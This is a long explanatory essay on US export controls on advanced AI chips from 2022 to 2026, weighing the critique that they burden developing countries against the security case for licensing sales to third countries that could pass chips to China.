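# The development-equity critique of US AI chip export controls and its replies

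## What the chip controls restrict and how unequally computing power is spread

US export controls on AI chips require sellers to get an export licence from the American government before shipping the most powerful AI processors to certain countries or buyers. The United States introduced the controls in October 2022 to keep China from building advanced military and intelligence systems on American technology, and has widened them several times since. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules.

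Countries differ enormously in how much computing power for AI, or compute, they have, a gap researchers call the compute divide. The development-equity critique is that US chip controls, adopted for security reasons, make this gap harder to close for developing countries that threaten nobody. Defenders answer that the controls cover only the most advanced chips, that countries can rent compute instead of owning it, and that looser rules would let Chinese companies get the chips through third countries. Judging these arguments requires knowing something about the chips, the rules as of December 2026, and where the world's compute is.

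### Chips for training and chips for running

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a very long list of numbers called parameters. To produce an answer, a computer turns the user's request into numbers and multiplies them by the parameters, which takes many billions of multiplications. Most of these do not depend on one another, so a processor that carries out thousands at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary computer processor, which does a few at a time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first designed for video games, work this way and became the standard AI chip. Nvidia, a Californian company, leads the market. It launched its H100 chip in 2023, and analysts now often give the size of a data centre in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

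Training sets a model's parameters. Developers feed the model huge quantities of text, images or other data and adjust them slightly after each batch to improve the model's outputs. For a leading model, this takes thousands of chips, linked by fast connections, for weeks or months. Running a finished model, which engineers call "inference", leaves the parameters fixed. Each request uses a small number of chips for a short time, but a service with millions of users still needs a great many chips in total.

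The difference between training and running models affects where chips end up. Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, interviewed ten experts from cloud companies, research and policy, who said that a developer can usually send a training job to a data centre on another continent with little loss. But a voice assistant becomes slow to respond when its server is far from the user, so companies spread the chips that run models more widely than the chips that train them. Chips too old and slow for training can also keep running models for years.

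### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but does not make them there. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. A finished chip may go from Taiwan to a server factory and then to a data centre in Malaysia without entering the United States.

US law covers chips made abroad through the foreign direct product rule. The rule subjects an item to American export regulations if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself a product of such technology. Nearly every advanced chip meets this test, because chip designers everywhere depend on American design software and fabrication plants depend on American tools. The version of the rule for AI chips applies to all destinations, and BIS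 kept that scope in its latest revision, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The foreign direct product rule determines only whether American regulations apply to a chip. Whether a particular sale needs a licence depends on separate lists of chips, countries and end uses. After the first sale, reselling the chip to another country or transferring it to another company in the same country can require a separate licence.

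Exports that require a licence can still go ahead if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves them. BIS reviews applications under a published policy, which may be a presumption of denial, a presumption of approval, or case-by-case review with no presumption. It can change this policy without changing the list of controlled goods. In January 2026, for instance, the BIS rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

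### From one country to dozens, 2022 to 2025

The October 2022 controls required a licence for advanced AI chips going to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, modified versions of its best chips that fell outside the restrictions.

BIS closed that gap in October 2023 with a package of rules that took effect on 17 November. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, a trade law firm's summary from the week of the announcement, records that the package kept the China-wide requirement and added both products and destinations. BIS took the destinations from three existing lists in its regulations rather than drawing up a new list of countries that posed a risk in AI: Country Group D:1 (countries that raise national-security concerns), D:4 (missile-technology concerns) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including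 China).

The 2023 extension first brought the controls to the developing world. The three groups include wealthy Gulf states such as Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, as well as Vietnam, Cambodia, Laos, Mongolia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Egypt and Jordan. They also include some of the world's poorest countries, among them the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti, Somalia and Sudan. They exclude India, Indonesia, Brazil and most of sub-Saharan Africa, including Nigeria and Kenya. The extension therefore burdened only some developing countries, mostly for reasons that predate the AI boom.

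The same package added an ownership test. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the company takes delivery. For example, they need a licence to supply a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Thailand.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published a far broader scheme, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually known as the diffusion rule. It would have required authorisation for advanced chips going almost anywhere in the world, and it sorted countries into three tiers:

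- The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 close allies, such as Japan, the United Kingdom and Germany. Buyers there could import chips more or less freely.
- The bottom tier consisted of the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, for which the near-total restrictions stayed.
- Everyone else fell into the middle tier, with a cap on total imports for each country of roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027. Small orders did not count towards the cap, and companies or governments that accepted security conditions could get more.

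The diffusion rule is so prominent in the equity debate because of its middle tier. This tier included nearly the whole developing world, including India, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Kenya. It also included some prosperous countries, such as Switzerland, Poland, Israel and Singapore. BIS presented the rule as a way to give access to countries willing to take precautions. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until 15 January 2026 to comply with the rest.

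In May 2025, days before the first deadline, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule and would replace it. BIS did not formally remove the rule until November 2026, though many accounts treat the 2025 announcement as the repeal. In the meantime, the rule's text caused confusion because its drafters had moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies from one section of the regulations to another. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) recounts that exporters began asking whether this older requirement had lapsed when BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule. BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that it had not. *Enforcement pause has limits* (2026), an alert on that answer from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, stresses that the requirement had been in force throughout.

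The caps on middle-tier countries never limited any shipments, so they are little help in judging what the controls have done. They are still good evidence of what an American government was once prepared to do.

### The November 2026 remote access rule

Until that month the controls had a large gap. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent time on them in someone else's data centre abroad, which is known as remote access. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces the gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export. BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014, when few people had AI in mind. By 2026 Chinese companies were training models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, according to a Reuters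 report in The Straits Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

The new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), appeared on 16 November 2026 and took effect on 19 November, the day it was published in the Federal Register. It is an "interim final" rule, so it binds companies at once, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise it. Following an executive order, it uses "super intelligence" wherever earlier rules had "artificial intelligence". The rule contains two new licence requirements that work quite differently.

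One concerns data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in a D:5 country or Macau. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in US chip rules; that is roughly 760 H100s. Some details of this requirement matter to data centre operators in third countries:

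- Facilities that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between sites.
- A data centre that takes on such customers later, after importing its chips for some other purpose, needs a licence at that point.
- Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".
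- Systems that recommend products or posts, of the kind online shops and social media companies use, are exempt.

BIS will review these applications case by case. China is evidently the target, but D:5 also includes the Congo, Haiti and Somalia, so companies from those countries face the same limit on what they may rent. Few of them could afford 760 H100s, so the limit probably has almost no effect on them for now.

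The other new requirement is that exporters get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS says the reason is "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", which means chips passing from an approved buyer to a prohibited one. All but Singapore, which is one of the richest countries in the world, are middle-income economies of the kind the development-equity critique is about. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

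American companies are exempt from the five-country requirement. If the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, the chips can go to Malaysia or Brazil without a licence, provided certain reports are filed. Accounts differ on who must file them and how often. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the exempt companies file monthly reports, while Morrison Foerster says whoever exports or transfers the chips must file. Either way, an American cloud company building in Johor can import chips without the licence that a Malaysian competitor there must apply for.

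The rule partly returns other countries to their position before 2025. It removes the diffusion rule's worldwide licence requirement and the control on exporting the parameters of advanced AI models, and restores the licence requirements for the D:1, D:4 and D:5 groups. A buyer does not need a licence merely for being in India, Kenya, Nigeria or Mexico, but does need one if it has a parent company in an embargoed country or runs a large data centre for customers from one. BIS will still watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and the penalties it lists include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the export control system.

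BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the rule's drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, an unusual origin. It describes the aim narrowly, as bringing remote access into line with existing limits on physical shipments.

Washington has tried to license access to AI models as well as chips. In June 2026 the Commerce Department briefly required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign person access to two of its models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, treat this as proof that access to AI can disappear within days.

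### Where the compute is

Nobody publishes a full inventory of the world's AI chips. Cloud companies treat the numbers as trade secrets, and none of the experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed would or could supply them. But cloud companies do tell customers which types of chip they can rent in each "region", a cluster of linked data centres near a city. So in October 2023 the three researchers went through the websites and customer interfaces of the six largest providers, three American (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent), and recorded which chip types each region offered.

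They found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered GPUs. China had 27 of the 101 and the United States 22, nearly half between them. The most advanced chips were spread even less evenly. Of the nine regions that offered the H100, then the best chip available, eight were in the United States and one in the Netherlands. Africa had one region with GPUs, in South Africa, and its newest chip dated from 2017.

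The researchers used these data to sort countries into three groups. "Compute North" countries host chips suited to training models, which in 2023 meant the H100 or its 2020 predecessor, the A100. "Compute South" countries host only the V100, a 2017 chip that can run many models but is too slow for serious training. "Compute Desert" countries host no AI chips in the public cloud.

| Group | Best chips on offer in October 2023 | Countries and territories in October 2023 | Number in the 2025 census |
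|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 or H100 | 17: United States, China, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Hong Kong, India, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, United Kingdom | 24 |
| Compute South | V100 | 13: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan, Thailand, Turkey | 9 |
| Compute Desert | None | All others | All others |

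The right-hand column comes from a newer count by the same team, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu's *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), which covers nine providers with about 70 per cent of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports totals of 225 cloud regions, 132 of them with AI chips. Those 132 are in 33 countries, 24 of which have training-grade compute. Seven more countries appear to have gained training-grade compute in about two years, but some of that rise may come from counting nine companies instead of six. The number of countries with any AI chips in the cloud rose only from 30 to 33, which leaves some 160 countries with none.

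The groups roughly track income. Lehdonvirta and colleagues write that every lower-income and lower-middle-income country was in the Desert in 2023, but India, which the World Bank classes as lower-middle-income, was in their top group. Norway, Belgium and Finland, all rich countries, were in the Desert. A rich country can cope with being in the Desert because it can afford to build its own machines and has allies whose machines it can borrow. Finland hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with nearly 12,000 GPUs, which the census does not count because it is not a commercial cloud. The census also leaves out companies' private clusters and Google's own AI chips.

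The census's biggest weakness is that it counts regions, not chips, so a site with a few hundred GPUs weighs as much as one with a hundred thousand. The experts thought American regions probably held more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere. If they were right, the true divide is wider than it appears in the census. The threshold for the top group also rises over time. An A100 counted as training-grade in 2023, but the compute used to train leading models was then doubling about every six months, so a country that has A100s and adds nothing newer falls out of the top group.

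The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the best recent figure for shares of computing power in its Sovereign AI Index in April 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing the index, write that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the compute used to develop and run frontier AI systems.

This number is a poor measure of the gap between rich and poor countries, though people often quote it as one. The remaining tenth also covers Japan, the Gulf states and all of Europe, so poor countries' share must be much less than 10 per cent, but the figure doesn't show how much less. China, one of the two countries that hold the rest, is itself a middle-income country and the main target of the controls. Where computing power is located also differs from who controls it. Hawkins and colleagues separate three questions that the phrase "a country's compute"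 combines: whose territory the data centre stands on, which country's company owns it, and which country's company supplied the chips. A Microsoft data centre in Malaysia, full of Nvidia chips, is Malaysian by the first test and American by the other two.

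## The case that the controls are unfair to developing countries

The people who call the controls unfair include international lawyers, philosophers, an Indian specialist in responsible AI and Brazilian journalists, and they do not all object to the same thing. Most of their arguments nonetheless share a core:

1. A country's economic development will increasingly depend on access to compute.
2. US chip controls make compute scarcer, dearer or less certain for many developing countries that threaten nobody.
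3. Those countries did not create the risk that the controls address, and they have no say in the rules.
4. A state that makes others pay for its security, when they neither caused the danger nor agreed to the cost, owes them compensation.
5. So the burden on developing countries is unjust unless the United States makes up for it, with money, with access to compute or in some other way.

Critics often leave the fourth premise unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

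In United Nations University's *The Algorithm Divide*, Tshilidzi Marwala argues for the first premise. Countries such as South Korea and China grew richer by moving from farming to light manufacturing, and then to more advanced industry and services. Marwala thinks AI is removing those steps. Companies with automated factories have less reason to manufacture where wages are low, and AI is taking over the call-centre work, data entry and basic accounting that were the first services India, the Philippines and Kenya exported. Marwala offers little data for this forecast. The forecast also doesn't quite establish the premise, because a country could depend heavily on AI while renting all its compute from abroad.

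The second premise covers several kinds of harm. The diffusion rule's caps would have made compute scarcer across the middle tier, but BIS never enforced them. In late 2026 the harm easiest to find is uncertainty. BIS may well approve most licence applications for Malaysia or Brazil, but neither a company deciding whether to build a large data centre nor its bank can know that in advance. Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. Investors and lenders began to reassess the risks within ten days of the November rule, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa 2026), and projects that rely on Chinese customers look most exposed. *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (Queiroz 2026) describes a Brazilian government supercomputer project of about R$1 billion that may require thousands of advanced chips. Even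 with funding and a supplier, Brazil could still have to wait for a US licence.

The third premise holds much better for some countries than for others. In November, BIS singled out five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, because it thinks chips are especially likely to leak from them. In its view, these countries add to the risk whatever their governments intend. BIS makes no such claim about India, Kenya or Nigeria, but buyers there have mostly not needed a licence since November, so the controls now place little burden on the countries for which the premise is strongest. Under the rules of December 2026, the argument applies best to Brazil and to poorer countries on the older lists, such as Laos, Egypt and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which need licences for reasons that have little to do with AI.

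The fourth premise resembles the principle that a government should compensate a farmer whose field it takes for a railway. Most legal systems require this, because otherwise one person would bear the loss for something that benefits everybody. Critics of the controls see countries like Brazil and Laos as being in the farmer's position.

Critics make three complaints, which call for different remedies. They object to who bears the burden of the controls, to developing countries remaining customers of foreign companies, and to how Washington classifies countries.

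### Who bears the cost

The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders*, an essay on AI and global justice, applies the work of three political philosophers to the controls:

- Aaron James holds that international trade is a cooperative practice and must offer fair gains to everyone who takes part. His example is the strict intellectual property regime of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which is fair between rich countries but costs developing ones gains they should have had. Chip controls may tilt trade in a similar way.
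- Laura Valentini argues that global economic systems coerce people, and that at some point such coercion is incompatible with respecting them as equals. The essay counts unilateral control over chips as coercion of this kind if its effects are severe enough.
- Charles Beitz starts from the fact that national economies depend on one another, which makes the distribution of essential resources a question of justice between countries. On this view compute is becoming a resource like energy or water.

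Beitz's argument depends entirely on the first premise, and Valentini's requires serious harm. James's needs only a rule that gives some traders an unfair advantage. The exemption for American-owned companies in the November 2026 rule may well give such an advantage, and Queiroz thinks it creates a significant asymmetry between Brazilian and foreign investors.

Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024), in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, turn distributive justice into a legal duty. They argue that closing the AI divide is a matter of obligation rather than charity, and they find the obligation in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. Article 2(1) commits the parties to pursue the covenant's rights partly through international assistance and cooperation, and Article 15 includes a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. From this the three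 lawyers derive four tests:

- **Benefit allocation:** who receives the gains from AI.
- **Cost-bearance:** who carries the costs.
- **Voice in standards:** whether poorer countries take part in writing the rules.
- **Capacity building:** whether those countries become more able to develop and use AI themselves.

The framework is meant for the whole AI economy, including energy, finance and climate risk, but it is easy to apply to the November rule. The rule does badly on most of the framework's criteria. A Brazilian buyer bears a burden that an American buyer in Brazil does not. The affected countries had no vote on the rule. The official summary lists restrictions, exemptions and possible penalties, but no help with building capacity. Benefit allocation is harder to judge, because defenders of the rule believe keeping chips from China's military protects many countries besides the United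 States.

A serious weakness in the legal basis is that the United States signed the covenant in 1977 but never ratified it, so the covenant does not bind it as treaty law. The four tests can still serve as a moral standard, but they would then need support from arguments such as James's or Valentini's.

### Remaining a customer

A country given generous free time on American servers as compensation could still object that it was using AI that others own, on terms that others set. *TWAILing AI Governance*, an essay in TWAILR, a journal of Third World approaches to international law, describes the Global South as largely a consumer of AI innovation rather than a producer.

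Ereli (2026), in *The Compute Hierarchy*, uses two ideas from political science to explain why this might matter even to a country with plenty of access. Susan Strange's "structural power" is the ability to set the framework within which everyone else has to act, rather than to make a particular country do something. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's "weaponised interdependence" can arise when much of the world's business passes through a few hubs, because whoever controls a hub can monitor the traffic and cut users off. Ereli thinks AI compute is a textbook case. Nvidia has an estimated 88 per cent of the market for AI GPUs, and three American companies have more than 60 per cent of the cloud market.

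The usual way for a country to secure access is to align itself closely with the United States. It then gets chips, models and recognition as a trusted partner, but its future supply depends on staying aligned. The November rule adds to the pressure because the simplest way for Malaysia or Brazil to get a large AI data centre without a licence is to let an American company build and own it. This increases the compute within the country's borders but leaves control of it abroad.

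BIS was fairly open about wanting to preserve an American lead when it wrote the diffusion rule. *The US AI Diffusion Framework*, in The Diplomat, quotes the agency's explanation that buyers in the middle tier would be able to develop "any AI models short of the frontier". That is a generous allowance for someone who mainly wants useful AI in hospitals and schools, but to someone worried about dependence it is close to an admission that the rule would keep these countries dependent. A Tech Policy Press article on the politics of sharing AI's benefits finds that countries outside the rich West emphasise sovereignty and control over AI, and that these aims barely influence the decisions of the powers that have the technology.

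The controls did not create this dependence. Without them, Kenya would still buy chips from Nvidia and rent servers from Amazon. The controls let a government interrupt that supply for political reasons, but that is not new either. The Cairo Review describes how the Reagan administration argued for years over whether India could buy an American supercomputer. The Pentagon objected because India had a nuclear weapons programme and close ties to the Soviet Union, but the Commerce Department eventually licensed a mid-powered Cray machine. Ereli also concedes that the barriers in the poorest countries are mainly material: unreliable electricity, poor connections, and shortages of skilled people and capital.

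### Classified without consent, reasons or appeal

Shivam Kumar, a law student at the University of Allahabad, objects to the controls on procedural grounds in *Rationed Intelligence* (2026), an essay on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog. He argues that a single state sorts all the others into categories of trust, with no international rule governing how it does so. A country in the middle category has no right to an explanation and nowhere to contest its place. Kumar deliberately leaves open whether the controls are good policy.

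Kumar's essay, published in June 2026, mostly concerns the diffusion rule's three tiers, which never operated. But his complaint fits the November rule quite well. BIS put that rule into force within days and asked for comments afterwards. On 18 November, the day before it came into force, Malaysia's trade minister was still asking Washington what the rule meant. He said his ministry would notify 117 approved data centre projects once the Americans had officially communicated their requirements, as Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports.

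Brazil has the stronger complaint about BIS's reasons. BIS says all five countries pose a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, but Queiroz notes that it identifies no Brazilian company and gives no evidence of diversion in Brazil. Raj Shekhar of Nasscom, the Indian software industry association, proposed a sensible standard in an article on the diffusion rule. He accepted controls on China and on countries that help China evade them, provided the United States relies on "evidence rather than speculation". He thought it disproportionate to restrict about 150 countries, including a strategic partner such as India. BIS could answer that publishing its evidence would expose intelligence sources or live investigations. That might justify withholding some of the evidence, but it hardly justifies giving a country no indication of what it would have to change to get off the list.

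Kumar's claim about appeals needs a qualification, because a company can appeal within BIS if the agency refuses it a licence. But the appeal procedure does not cover the making of regulations, so neither the company nor its government can use it to challenge the decision to list the country.

In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) see developing countries' lack of a voice in AI policy as part of a cycle. Countries with weak education systems and digital infrastructure have little access to the forums where governments and companies decide that policy. Western-dominated rules then sideline these countries' priorities, which keeps them dependent.

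Kumar compares the chip tiers with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars every other member from acquiring nuclear weapons. Developing countries complained that the treaty locked in an existing hierarchy under the appearance of universal law. The chip rules compare less favourably with the treaty than he suggests in one respect, because no country agreed to its place on an American chip list. Nearly every state chose to join the treaty, and members without nuclear weapons were promised help with peaceful nuclear technology. But the chip rules are better in that BIS can take a country off its lists at any time, while the treaty counts as nuclear-weapon states only countries that had exploded a device before 1967, so no others can qualify later.

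### What international law requires

Kumar begins his legal argument by conceding that states have a recognised right to decide what leaves their territory, and that international law limits that right only modestly. He then looks for those limits in three places.

Kumar thinks that when one state imposes a hierarchy of access to compute, it undermines the principle of sovereign equality in Article 2(1) of the UN Charter. But sovereign equality gives states the same legal standing and does not oblige them to trade with everybody on the same terms. In 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice similarly held that a state need not continue trade relations longer than it sees fit unless a treaty or other specific obligation requires it to.

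He also relies on the UN General Assembly's 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development. He argues that if one government's security preferences determine who gets the infrastructure of a modern economy, an executive order can in effect cancel that right. This seems to describe correctly how power works, but it is a weak legal argument because General Assembly declarations do not bind states by themselves, and the United States cast the only vote against this one.

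Trade law offers the most promising limit. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) generally forbids WTO members to restrict exports by quota or licence, but Article XXI lets them take measures to protect their essential security interests. The United States maintains that each government judges for itself what those interests require, so no panel can review that judgement. A WTO panel rejected that position in 2019 in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, a case Ukraine brought over Russian restrictions on goods crossing Russia. The panel held that it could examine for itself whether a war or other emergency in international relations existed, but it left governments much discretion over how to respond, and it found in Russia's favour.

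If Brazil brought a complaint, the outcome would probably depend largely on whether the rivalry between the United States and China amounts to such an emergency, and whether licensing chips for Brazil is a plausible response to it. No WTO panel has yet ruled on AI chips. Winning might also achieve little, because a losing government can leave the dispute unresolved by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has lacked the members to hear cases since December 2019. All this makes it hard to show that the controls are illegal. Kumar's essay works better as an argument for new law, and his requests are moderate. He asks for a principled and public basis for classifying countries, participation by the countries affected, and some procedure for review.

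### What governments have said

Governments of developing countries have complained often about unequal access to AI and much less often, at least in public, about American chip controls.

In July 2025, the leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, adopted a statement on AI in Rio de Janeiro. *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (Cardoso, 2025) reports that they called for open-source AI, sharing of technology and knowledge between countries, and global governance under UN leadership. They also wanted fair access for all countries regardless of their level of development, according to *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few* (D’Auria), published on the summit's official site. The summit's broader statement, the *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (BRICS, 2025), reaffirms a commitment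 to sovereign equality, and a passage quoted in *Global AI governance must address needs of all nations* (TASS, 2025) calls for AI governance that addresses "the needs of all countries". The leaders also objected to unilateral trade measures that break WTO rules but, according to LatestLY (2025), did not name the United States.

None of these passages mentions chip controls. China and Russia, both under American arms embargoes, helped write them and have their own reasons to want the controls to end. A wider group of 86 countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration at India's AI summit in February 2026. *The New Delhi Declaration will help the Global South fight AI colonialism* (2026), an editorial in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, praises the declaration more strongly than diplomats usually would. In Africa the emphasis is on building AI capacity. According to United Nations University's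 article, the African Union's AI strategy aims to coordinate resources and data governance and to connect AI with the continent's free trade area.

Most of the five countries named in November promised to cooperate. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) collected the first reactions. Singapore said it did not condone companies that use their association with it to break other countries' laws. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said the country did not want to become a hub for passing American goods to China and would scrutinise data centres more closely. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking its industry about the likely effects. Brazil's government also began assessing the rule's impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026).

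Malaysia's position is the most complicated. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the trade minister told data centre operators to comply. On 1 December the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by US companies go only to the United States. It would not accept any condition that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). These conditions are separate from the November rule, which concerns chips shipped to Malaysia or transferred within it. Five days later Anwar called the restrictions quite worrying, though under control for now, and two ministers were to assess their impact, according to Malaysiakini's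 *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

These responses weaken any claim to speak for a united Global South, but they are poor evidence that the five governments consider the rule fair, because these governments have good reason to keep any objections private. BIS has threatened penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, and Anwar reminded parliament that Google alone has a US$15 billion project in Malaysia.

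### Replies on principle

Some replies to the critics would hold even if all their factual claims about the burden were true. One is that states have no general duty to sell. Brazil does not own Nvidia's chips, so the United States takes nothing from Brazil when it withholds them.

This reply works well against the claim that countries are entitled to chips, but less well against the complaint about coercion, because the US government is not the seller. It intervenes when Nvidia wants to sell chips, perhaps made in Taiwan, to a Brazilian company that wants to buy them. Companies around the world comply because, as Kumar explains, losing access to American software, customers and banks would ruin most of them. Defenders can point out that every export control comes between a willing buyer and a willing seller, including controls on missiles that few people think unjust. But then the justification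 rests on how dangerous the sale is, which the United States has to show, rather than on its freedom to keep what it owns.

Another reply is that any principled criteria that replaced the present system would also sort countries and disadvantage some of them. Kumar admits this, and adds that technologically advanced states would have the most influence over what counted as principled. He still thinks some sorting systems are better than others, and cites the replacement of CoCom, the Western bloc's Cold War export control committee, by the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996. Wassenaar brought in more states, published its control lists and reviewed them regularly.

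His example also shows the main difficulty with his proposal. Wassenaar works by consensus, and by his own account Russia has effectively blocked new controls on advanced chips there since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Including every affected state in the decision would include the states that the controls target. A duty to publish criteria and hear objections would address much of the procedural complaint without giving anyone a veto.

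Defenders of the controls also question whether China, the argument's most powerful advocate, makes it in good faith. In 2024 China announced an AI capacity-building plan that offered cooperation to all countries, "especially the fellow developing countries", as quoted in The Diplomat. A year later, *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance* (Sun 2025), a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, presented the statement as a step towards global equity. But China has export controls of its own. In August 2020 it added some AI technologies, including software that recommends content to individual users, to its catalogue of restricted exports.

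These restrictions weaken China's standing to lecture others about open access, but they do not make the burden on Brazil or Laos fairer. Neither country is responsible for whether Beijing acts consistently. If the fourth premise is sound, China also owes compensation wherever its controls burden countries that had no part in the danger.

The strongest reply to the fourth premise is that the controls may protect other countries as well as the United States. The Cairo Review essay acknowledges that if the controls slow a dangerous AI race and give developers time to work on safety, the whole world might be better off, including developing countries. Those countries would then share in the benefits of the controls, and would be owed less compensation or none. The essay responds that claims of justice may be strict, so that a government cannot simply trade them against other interests, and that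 the controls may not work. The first point needs a much fuller defence, since few people believe that a country must never bear a small burden to prevent a large shared danger. The second depends on how dangerous it is to sell chips to third countries and how much of that danger the controls remove.

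## The security case for controlling sales to third countries

Defenders of the controls point out that AI chips are easy to resell and can be used remotely. If the United States banned only direct sales to China, Chinese companies could get the same computing power through Malaysia, Brazil or any other country to which Nvidia shipped freely. Defenders therefore see licence requirements for those countries mainly as part of the ban on China, rather than as a response to any threat from the countries themselves.

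The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the diffusion rule, cites US intelligence assessments that AI could support advanced weapons, powerful cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and could help people without specialist training make weapons of mass destruction. In one example, a model trained on chemical or biological data gives a would-be attacker protocols and helps fix mistakes. BIS also expected AI to widen access to healthcare, education and food if vetted operators ran it under secure conditions. Lennart Heim's RAND paper, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), describes the rule as an attempt to use control over compute to keep America's lead, manage the risks and spread the benefits at the same time.

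### Four routes to China

Resale is the simplest way around the controls. A company in a country without controls buys servers lawfully and resells them to a Chinese customer, either directly or through a dealer. Data centre chips cost about $30,000 each, as Heim said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast on the diffusion rule, so a hundred of them are worth around $3 million. On the same podcast, Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND, said that BIS has limited means to enforce the controls and no baseline record of where the world's chips are. He compared checking every data centre to finding a needle in a haystack. When a sale needs a licence, BIS learns the buyer, quantity and destination before the chips leave. Without a licence requirement, it may learn of the chips only once they are in China.

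BIS can also check on chips after they are exported. The diffusion rule, archived by AGORA as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), would have made large authorised operators account for their chips twice a year. Applicants from the middle tier also had to explain how they would verify that the chips were still in the approved country. One way is to time a server's reply to a signal. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip between a computer in Kuala Lumpur and a server takes two milliseconds or less, the server must be within about 200 kilometres and cannot be in Shenzhen.

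Chinese companies can also buy chips through their own subsidiaries abroad. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, quotes BIS's finding that they had used subsidiaries "in a range of uncontrolled destinations" to do so. Such purchases have needed a licence since November 2023 wherever the subsidiary is, but the requirement works only if the seller finds out who owns the buyer. A Chinese parent can hide behind a local shareholder or a chain of holding companies, and a seller with a large order has little reason to investigate. If every buyer in the country needs a licence, BIS checks who owns the buyer instead of leaving that to the seller.

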